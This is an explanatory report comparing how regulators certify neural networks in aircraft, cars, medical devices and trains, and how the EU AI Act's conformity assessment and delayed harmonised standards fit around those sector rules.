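NPA 2025-07 covers AI levels 1 and 2, which are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A landing aid that only advises the pilot is at AI level 1, but it could still need a high assurance level because a pilot who follows bad advice in fog may crash.

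The proposal is the first of four parts of the rulemaking. According to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), the second part will supply general means of compliance and guidance, and EASA plans to decide on both in 2027. The third and fourth will adapt the rules for individual areas of aviation, with consultations planned for the first and last quarters of 2026. EASA lists 14 existing regulations that the work affects, including the one on aircraft certification. The prediction in the 2021 survey that European regulation would not change was therefore too optimistic. Until the later parts are ready, a company building a landing system can read the general specifications but will not know exactly how they fit into the certification of an aeroplane.

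EASA's draft guidance already covers more than its proposed rules. On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds AI level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. But EASA is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02, so a developer of a pilotless aircraft has draft guidance but no corresponding proposed rule.

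### The draft industry standard

Specifications need an accepted means of compliance, and the most likely candidate is ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. EASA refers to the draft in NPA 2025-07. According to SAE Update (2024), the committee has mapped EASA's objectives to its own, which could spare developers from preparing two sets of evidence. SAE uses the prefix ARP for a recommended practice, but an earlier article, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, calls the document AS6983, with the prefix for a standard.

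The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines it as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as "a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent can consist of several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of one piece. In the landing system, it would include the network and the code that crops and scales each picture for it. Developers would apply the new standard to the constituent and the existing standards to the parts outside it, such as the display.

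Under the draft, a model in service counts as ordinary software, so it is either correct and qualified or neither, possibly with a list of known problems. Because a network is expected to make occasional errors, the committee defines safety in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. A network can therefore be "correct" even if it misses some runways, provided it misses few enough under the agreed test conditions. The choice of those conditions matters as much as the threshold.

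The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It leaves out information security and human factors, and defers reinforcement learning to a second issue. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level above C. The committee chose these limits because it has little experience with the technology and wants to restrict what can go wrong at first.

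The cap at level C restricts airliners much more than small aircraft. In a large aeroplane, it excludes any network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. But in a light single-engine aeroplane, a main system whose failure could be catastrophic may need only level C, and for small drones the FAA considers level D may be enough even for a system that could cause loss of control. The standard could therefore cover a network that lands a light aeroplane but not the same network in an airliner.

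The schedule for ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, after a second SAE ballot in March. In its annual report, EUROCAE moved the target to the third quarter of 2026, although it reported strong agreement on the technical content. The working group's page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and the group's next meeting is on 7 December. The use cases and supporting information, which developers will probably need to apply the standard, are due in June 2027.

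### How the FAA's approach differs

The FAA does not expect to need new regulations for networks that do not change once in service. Its existing rules require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, whatever technology it uses. The FAA lacks methods for showing that a trained network meets this requirement, and it wants to develop them on real projects, starting with those where a failure would do little harm.

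An applicant and the FAA first agree on criteria in an issue paper written for the project. After several similar projects, the FAA plans to generalise the results into a position paper for that type of use, and later into advisory circulars, which set out accepted means of compliance. The roadmap lists three uses that the FAA expects to study early. The easiest to check, by far, is quickly approximating the solution of equations, as Collins's cruise-altitude network does. The other two are recognising features in an image and perceiving the surroundings.

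The FAA's approach keeps the criteria close to systems that somebody wants to build, but the agency does not normally publish issue papers, so a small company may have to repeat negotiations that a larger one has already finished. EASA's approach gives developers earlier notice of what they will have to show, but it may produce objectives that nobody knows how to meet, such as establishing useful limits on a network's error on new data.

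The agencies also describe AI differently. EASA uses terms such as human-AI teaming and trustworthiness. The FAA treats AI as a tool, avoids the word "trust" and insists that AI "cannot be a copilot". The FAA worries that pilots who think of a system as a colleague will expect it to fail as a person would, and that it will be unclear who is responsible for the system's mistakes. EASA's framework includes ethics and public acceptance, whereas the FAA considers bias only where it affects safety. For example, the designer of a pilot-health monitor would have to show that it works across the whole pilot community.

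The FAA does not expect a solution soon for systems that keep learning in service. It cannot examine each version in advance, so the developer would have to assure the safety of the learning process itself, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA gives such systems low priority. A developer may collect data in flight, retrain a fixed network on the ground and install the new version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. According to Evans, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation hopes developers will be able to update models periodically without full recertification. Regulators and industry have not yet worked out how to allow this.

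Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA does not predict how fast aviation will adopt AI. The FAA planned drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of 2024, and the first position papers for early 2026. It thought harmonised methods for highly critical networks might be possible within three to five years, given focused research.

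It is unclear how much of this the FAA has delivered. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, which could mean the documents are finished, delayed or still internal. For autopilots that adapt in flight, a related technology, the FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) tells applicants to coordinate their proposals with the FAA, which is still drafting policy.

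The FAA and EASA want their methods to converge. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the agencies' leaders would regularly review work on certification pathways and flight-deck automation. Both agencies have also supported the committee behind ED-324, which may do more for convergence than these reviews.

### Which airborne networks have regulators approved?

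The best-documented case is still Collins's cruise-altitude network, at level D. Even with the agreed means of compliance, the developer still has to produce the evidence and the FAA has to approve the equipment for use in an aircraft. Evans quotes Ford saying that Collins and the FAA "proved it could be done", but gives no certificate or approval date.

He also does not mention any special conditions, which are additional requirements that the FAA sets for a particular design when its regulations do not adequately cover a novel feature. Under the roadmap, special conditions would record the criteria from individual projects so that later applicants can learn from them. Collins may not have needed any, since an issue paper can settle how to meet an existing rule. There may be other approvals that outsiders have not heard of, because normally only the FAA and the applicant see issue papers.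 The FAA said in 2024 that it was reviewing many applications developed with machine learning.

Several more ambitious systems have reached the demonstration stage. Joby uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and the rest of its autonomy software uses conventional methods. Durand described a test in which the aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. EASA's concept paper includes Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing as examples, but the developers applied the guidelines only partially, to try them out. A successful demonstration shows that a function can work, but approval would also require evidence about conditions the demonstration did not cover.

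Regulators have gone further with ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems whose risk models, according to the FAA, came from machine learning. In March 2025 the European Commission adopted a regulation as part of EASA's work to permit ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. However, ACAS Xa looks up its advice in numerical tables that engineers computed in advance and does not run a neural network in the cockpit.

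## How are neural networks approved in cars, medical devices and trains?

Neural networks are rare in certified aircraft but common in cars and hospitals. Most of the approval rules for cars and medical devices predate the technology, and a manufacturer can often satisfy them without explaining how its network reaches an answer. In the United States, no federal regulator has to review the safety evidence before a car is sold. Railways are more cautious and largely keep neural networks out of safety functions.

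| Product | Who decides | When | Main evidence | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, countries with type approval | National approval authority | Before sale | Company audit, safety case, tests | Safe driving in situations nobody thought to test |
| Self-driving car, United States | The manufacturer, though the regulator can order a recall | Regulator acts mostly after sale | The manufacturer's own tests, then crash reports | Anything the federal standards do not measure, including most of what the network does |
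| Medical device, United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Before sale | Usually a comparison with an earlier device | Benefit to patients, and often performance in other hospitals |
| Train, European Union | EU Agency for Railways or a national authority | Before use | Independent assessments, including of how the software was developed | Whether a network could safely perform a safety function |

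### Type approval and self-certification

A carmaker in the EU or Japan needs type approval. An authority examines a vehicle and its documents, and the approval covers every car of that type. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that these countries belong to a 1958 UN agreement and recognise one another's approvals. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls.

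Type approval is fairly simple for a system that only brakes for pedestrians. Under UN Regulation 152, the authority checks on a test track whether a car driven towards a dummy pedestrian brakes in time. The test is the same whether a neural network or a set of written rules recognises the dummy. Anyone can repeat the test, but it covers only a few scenes, so a car can pass and still fail to recognise a road worker in a reflective jacket.

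That risk is easier to accept while a person is driving. The same applies to systems that help with steering and speed but leave the driver responsible. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval rules for these systems. A car that drives itself has no attentive driver to catch the mistake, and a few track tests are much weaker evidence of safety.

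### The UN rules for self-driving cars

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for members of the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of the 1998 agreement, which include the United States, Canada and China. Both apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over.

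Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July and still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The global regulation is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, and must notify the forum in writing if it concludes that it cannot.

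Suppose the carmaker with the pedestrian detector now wants its car to drive itself on the same country roads in daylight. Under Regulation 185, the carmaker must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the company's management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a session report collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

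The authority first audits the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the product. The duty to manage these risks extends to suppliers and software developers. An auditor might ask who decides that a mislabelled batch of pictures is serious enough to retrain the network, or how the carmaker learns that a supplier has changed the camera. A good result shows that the company is likely to notice and deal with problems, but it doesn't measure how well the car drives.

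The carmaker then submits its safety case. One claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. Simulation can vary the pedestrian's speed, height and clothing thousands of times. Track tests can repeat some of those scenes with a dummy, and drives on public roads can reveal scenes that nobody had simulated. Because most of the evidence may come from simulation, the carmaker also has to show that the simulator is credible, for example by comparing simulated braking distances with those on the track. UN News (2026) describes the credibility criteria as strict. The authority reviews the safety case and can run its own tests to confirm it.

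After approval, the carmaker must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions and driving outside the operational design domain. The car must carry a data recorder, so the authority can learn about a weakness the safety case missed, though possibly only after someone has been hurt.

Near misses could give earlier warning. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested two such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for spotting trends, but the data came from human drivers, and automated cars may get into dangerous situations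 in other ways.

### How good is a careful driver?

The rules do not define the competent and careful driver numerically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports the global regulation but objected to this benchmark in the draft because nobody can currently measure it. The United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or describe how a careful driver behaves.

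The choice can decide whether a car passes. Take a reference driver who needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At speed $v$, in metres per second, this driver stops within

$$d = v \cdot 1 + \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 7}$$

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the reference driver needs 36.5 metres to stop. If a child runs out 30 metres ahead, the reference driver hits the child, so an automated car that also does so has performed no worse. But a careful driver might have slowed to 40 km/h on seeing a row of parked cars with children playing nearby, and would then have stopped within 20 metres, so the same automated car fails if it is judged on its behaviour.

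The UN forum plans to settle some of this in a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists for possible adoption in March 2027. That leaves little time for authorities in countries that want to start approving cars soon after Regulation 185 takes effect. In September 2026 the United Kingdom also pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessments don't match any requirement.

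In many automated cars, one network detects objects and separate software plans the route and controls the brakes, so an investigator can see whether the car failed to detect a child or detected the child but braked too late. An end-to-end system instead uses a single AI model for everything from the camera picture to the driving decision. Japan told the working group in October 2026 that such systems may handle traffic more flexibly and need less detailed maps, but that their mistakes are hard to reproduce and explain. It proposed working out the issues before drafting any requirements. The group has until January 2029 to submit amendments, so end-to-end cars may well reach approval authorities before specific rules exist.

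According to Sandhu and colleagues, the rules also assume that the car's software does not change its behaviour by learning while driving, and the draft aviation standard makes the same assumption about aircraft software.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has its own mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative said in January that the national rules would build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

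### Why the United States has no equivalent approval

US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine whether its car complies. A brake standard can meet this requirement by setting a stopping distance, which anyone can measure. A safety case is harder to judge objectively because it is an argument, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether it succeeds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff to review safety cases before sale, and that no country can yet review them as deeply as the UN rules expect.

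The carmakers have an interest in avoiding a review, but their point about expertise deserves an answer. If an authority approves a safety case it doesn't understand, the public has little more than the manufacturer's word that the system is safe. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same difficulty and asks NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so, because otherwise safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The UN draft did call for an independent review within the manufacturer's process, but the Alliance complained that the draft left unclear whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

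NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance for now. In July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, management systems, testing and other subjects, and it will accept them for at least a year. It is also removing requirements that make no sense without a driver. One proposal, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, concerns a gear-shifting standard written for vehicles in which somebody operates manual controls. Such changes let a car without a steering wheel comply with the law, but they set no standard for how well it recognises people.

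NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports wants them to report the distance driven under automation too, because ten crashes in a million miles call for a different response than ten in a hundred million. With both figures, crash reports could eventually be better evidence of safety than anything available before sale, although showing safety this way would take an enormous number of miles. States can impose further conditions. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars.

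### Standards for the car's safety case

Neither the UN rules nor US law specifies exactly how a manufacturer should argue that a network is safe enough. Besides ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, three documents help manufacturers make this argument.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault. Developers applying it look for weaknesses in the design and for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For the pedestrian detector, the weakness might be that the network learned to rely on the outline of a body, and the triggering condition might be a jacket whose bright strips break up that outline. The standard sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The carmaker reduces the known hazardous ones by improving the design or narrowing the domain. It also searches for unknown ones,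 through varied tests and road driving, until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can analyse a triggering condition such as the jacket only once someone has thought of it or come across it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on machine learning that the other two ISO documents lack. Developers use it to turn a safety requirement for the car into requirements for the network's data, training and testing. If the car must detect road workers at 40 metres, the developers have to work out what pictures of road workers they need, check the labels, and explain why their test supports the claim that the car can do this. They also have to consider how the network might degrade in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard, and ISO uses the format when industry wants a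 document quickly.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for a fully autonomous product. It has long lists of subjects that the safety case has to cover, such as unusual road users, maintenance and the ways a simulator can give misleading results. A developer that decides a required item doesn't apply has to explain why. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for performance indicators that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold after deployment. For example, if a carmaker assumed that its car would meet one road worker in a reflective jacket per 10,000 km and it meets ten, the carmaker has to revisit the safety case.

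Using the three documents together should make it much harder to write a careless safety case. However, none of them sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so a manufacturer can follow all three and still choose an unconvincing threshold. Reviewers need a way to judge the resulting safety case, and methods for doing this are recent. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes examining how well the evidence supports each claim before judging the whole case.

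### Medical devices and the earlier device

In the US, the FDA must authorise most medical devices that rely on AI before they can be sold. Its public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025 and has continued to grow. Most of the listed devices are for radiology, and not all contain a deep neural network. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify medical devices above the lowest risk class.

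The FDA authorizes medical devices through three main routes. For devices with the highest risk, premarket approval requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, which usually means clinical trials. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a category for the device and sets conditions for that category. Almost all AI devices take the third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

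A new device can be substantially equivalent to an existing one only if both have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the existing one. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route for Viz.AI's ContaCT, which looks for signs of a blocked artery on brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. That decision created a category for software that helps doctors decide which scans to read first, and later manufacturers could compare their products with devices in that category.

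The comparison saves patients from waiting for a trial of every minor variation, and it gives small companies a clear target. But over a chain of comparisons, devices can become very different from the one the original evidence covered. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger found in a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that more than a third of the cleared AI devices had been compared directly with a device without AI. Small losses can also accumulate. If each new device could find 2% fewer cases than the last and still count as equivalent, the fifth device after the original would find about 10% fewer cases than the original. The FDA can prevent this by setting minimum performance for a whole category.

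The quality of the evidence does not depend on the approval route. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them, had a proper clinical trial before its De Novo authorisation in 2018. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Among the 819 with usable results, the system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 91% of the others. The trial took place where doctors would use the system, with staff who had no special experience of eye photography, so it tested the network in conditions close to its production environment.

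### Approving an update in advance

A manufacturer must normally make a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a network can be such a change. To avoid repeated submissions, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans. The agency finalised guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

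Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those images first. The company expects to retrain the network for a new model of portable X-ray machine. The first part of its plan describes this change and its limits. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks, for instance that the new version may catch more collapsed lungs but raise more false alarms. The FDA reviews all three parts along with the original device.

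The protocol might require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 90%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software finds. For a measured sensitivity $\hat{p}$ on $n$ pictures of collapsed lungs, the lower end is approximately

$$\hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If the retrained network finds 282 of 300 cases, its sensitivity is 94% and the lower end of the confidence interval is 91.3%, so it passes. If it finds 94 of 100, the sensitivity is the same but the lower end is 89.3%, so it fails because the test was too small.

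A careless protocol could still let a bad update through. For example, if only 30 of the 300 pictures came from the new portable machine, the network could find 21 of those cases and 261 of the other 270. The total would still be 282, but the software would miss 30% of the collapsed lungs on the machine that prompted the update. The protocol therefore needs a separate criterion, and enough pictures, for each machine. An FDA reviewer can catch this kind of flaw before any retraining.

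If the new version meets every criterion, the company can release it without another submission but has to document the change. If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. Extending the software from adults to children would normally need a new submission because it changes the intended use. The guidance also allows for updates that the software makes automatically. The current UN rules for cars and the draft aviation standard exclude such updates when the learning takes place in operation. Much depends on the protocol, because the FDA approves the test in advance and may not see the result before the new version is used on patients.

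In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed something similar for vehicles, an AI management system with rules for data, development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid approving a vehicle again after each update of its AI model. The Dutch proposal would rely on an audit of the company's processes, whereas the FDA's plan ties each permitted change to a particular device and to criteria fixed beforehand. The FDA's approach seems safer for a neural network.

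### How much clinical evidence do cleared devices have?

Many devices have much less evidence behind them than IDx-DR. In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the public summaries described only retrospective studies, in which the manufacturer runs the software on old records. Such a study can measure whether the network recognises a collapsed lung, for example, but not whether the alert reaches a doctor sooner or whether the doctor ignores it after too many false alarms.

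A larger and more recent review, published by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, found somewhat better results. Of 521 authorisations, 226 (43%) had no published clinical validation, 148 had prospective validation, and only 22 had randomised trials. Manufacturers also give the FDA confidential data, so a device without published validation may still have been tested. But without publication, a hospital can't check whether the tests resemble its own patients and equipment, which matters because medical networks can perform worse in a new hospital.

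In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* study, Lee and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI medical devices to 182 recall events, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more prone to recalls. This association doesn't establish that better trials would have prevented the recalls. A recall can stem from a software bug unrelated to the neural network, and companies that run careful trials may be more careful generally.

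### Railways keep networks out of safety functions

Before a train enters service in the EU, the EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority has to authorise it, drawing on assessments by independent bodies. For software, the main European standard is EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It grades software from basic integrity, for functions with little effect on safety, up to safety integrity level 4. Its table of design techniques makes no recommendation for or against machine learning at basic integrity and advises against it at levels 1 to 4. A developer can still use a discouraged technique if it justifies the choice, but for machine learning it has to persuade an assessor without an accepted method to cite.

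The draft amendment on AI, dated April 2026, does not change that position, because the drafters did not want to relax the restrictions while methods for verifying machine learning in railways are still immature. The amendment adds explanations and guidance but no new technical requirements, according to the part of the text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. The European standards body CENELEC asked its members to comment by 26 June 2026, and iTeh Standards gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

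The amendment mainly allows for AI as a development tool. It clarifies that the table applies to software running in the railway system and not directly to the tools developers use to produce it. A developer could have a language model draft requirements, suggest tests or write source code. The existing rules for tools still apply, and under the draft, developers should record the versions of models and data so that they can reproduce the results years later, even if a cloud service has closed. AI may therefore help write a signalling program, because people can review and test the finished code, but using a trained network to make signalling decisions remains discouraged.

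The draft gives four problems as the reasons, and neither existing techniques nor those under development can confidently be expected to solve them. Developers have to ensure that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify software whose structure they cannot analyse, validate that the network learned the right function, and deal with both deliberate attacks and networks that pick up correlations instead of causes. The first three problems closely match the gaps that engineers found in aviation's standards in 2021.

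Railways can be this cautious more easily than carmakers can. Driverless metros have run for decades on conventional software, because fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most people off the track. On an open line, developers of a driverless train would face the same problem as carmakers, but the train would have to recognise a person or a fallen tree from much farther away because it takes longer to stop.

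Suppose a company trained one network to recognise people and offered it for an emergency brake, a self-driving car, a hospital camera that warns nurses when a patient falls, and a driverless train. In the EU, the brake would have to stop for a dummy on a test track, and the self-driving car would need an audit and a safety case. In the United States, the hospital camera might need only a comparison with an earlier monitor. A European rail assessor would ask why the developer had used a discouraged technique. The company could reuse some of its data and test results, but it would have to build a new argument for each product, and no regulator could simply adopt another's judgement of how often the network misses a person.

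## Why is there no general process across sectors?

Tambon and colleagues found no certification method for machine-learning software in 2021, but their search was fairly narrow. It covered papers from January 2015 to September 2020, used search terms for cars and aircraft, and left out medicine, hardware and security. The 217 papers dealt with robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct proposals for certification. Researchers mostly studied these topics separately, with little variety in their datasets and models. One group might prove that small disturbances don't change a network's answer, while another measured how unsure the network was. A regulator could not learn from either result how robust or how certain a network must be before it is allowed to brake a car by itself.

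Since then, ISO has published guidance on machine learning in cars, the FDA has approved plans for retraining medical software, the UN has adopted rules for self-driving cars, and EASA has proposed rules for aviation. Each of these applies to only one sector. The strongest attempt at general rules is the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets common requirements for risky AI systems in many industries.

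### One law, several assessments

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes biometrics, hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Before sale, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. EU law calls this step conformity assessment.

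| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The company or an outside body, as the company chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, without them | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | The company itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | Whoever the law on the product names, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
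| Cars, aircraft, trains and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law names | Set by each sector, for machinery by 2 August 2028 |

In a self-assessment, the company checks its own quality management system, reviews its technical documentation, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, fits on a single page. Self-assessment is not certification, because no independent party gives assurance.

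In an outside assessment, a notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also test the AI system, and it later checks that the company still follows its approved procedures. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because of the current experience of product-safety certifiers and the different risks involved. The Commission may later extend it to more of the listed uses. If it does, *Article 43* requires it to consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

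The company that trained one network to recognise people offered it for an emergency brake, a self-driving car, a hospital camera and a driverless train. The brake, the car and the train stay under their own sectors' laws. Only the hospital camera would go through the AI Act's general assessment process, and only if the law on medical devices already requires an outside assessment of it.

### Why aviation and other sectors keep their own procedures

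The AI Act's requirements apply directly to some regulated products, such as medical devices, and assessors check compliance as part of the existing procedure. Almost none of the Act applies directly to aircraft, cars, trains and ships. Lawmakers must instead take its requirements into account when they next write rules for those sectors.

These sectors already had their own authorities, approval procedures and enforcement powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It repeats that future aviation rules should reflect the AI requirements without interfering with the existing system. EASA's proposed rules are the first result. A second approval by a body with expertise in AI but not aviation would add little, because the danger of a misread runway sign depends on how the crew and other systems respond.

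The same amendment, the Omnibus, narrowed the general process by moving machinery out of the group of products to which the Act applies directly. The Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching duties in the AI Act. Lawmakers had the reasonable aim of sparing companies from proving the same thing twice, but the EU is moving towards sector rules and away from a single procedure.

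The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the dates in the table. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the standards were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise the system.

Even after the duties start on the new dates, a company can keep selling a model without a new assessment if it lawfully sold at least one unit before then and has not significantly changed the design since. A hospital camera first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years with no assessment under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

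*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of Germany's national accreditation body, traces which procedure applies to which product. It finds that the relevant product laws together use all eight of the EU's standard assessment modules. Only some modules involve an outside body, and several include no audit of the company's quality management. Legislators chose these modules with hazards like sharp edges and faulty wiring in mind, mostly before anyone expected the products to contain AI.

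One serious gap they describe arises because a general law that takes its risk classes from sector laws also takes on their exceptions. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment, and most custom-made devices don't need one. Software made to order to support a diagnosis can therefore be exempt from all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, even though an error in it could cause a death.

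Jacobs and colleagues also argue that a one-time inspection of a network is inconclusive, because nobody can predict the network's behaviour well enough from the inspection alone. They say assessors should also examine the company and keep checking the system while it is in use. The original Act sometimes allowed an assessment of the product without the company, and the Commission's first proposal for the Omnibus would sometimes have allowed the reverse. The final text meets this objection by requiring both for products under the Act. A manufacturer may still avoid an outside assessment if the law on its product allows that and it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the requirements.

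### The missing standards

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't state what that means for a camera or a lift. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if it matches the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). This is similar to an accepted means of compliance in aviation.

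The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and so far there is one, EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission set a deadline of April 2025 and later extended it to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, almost three and a half years after the request.

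CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a quality management standard. The standard covers article 17 of the Act, on how a company should organise its work, but not the separate articles on data, accuracy and robustness. Following it fully therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity for anything its network does.

Other standards are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May 2026. Drafts on logging and cybersecurity went out the same month and should be published in 2027. A Luxembourg government list on Portail Qualité counts 35 documents in development by the European AI committee and 18 already published, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

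A biometrics company may assess itself only if it applies harmonised standards, so it will need a notified body if the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027. Manufacturers of other products would lose their option to avoid outside assessment for the same reason. More companies would then need assessors, whose numbers and experience lawmakers were already worried about.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier round of comments is positive, a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. The committee will address comments from that round in the next version, so the first edition may be published with known faults. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness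 about how these standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters because the standards will decide in practice what the law requires.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

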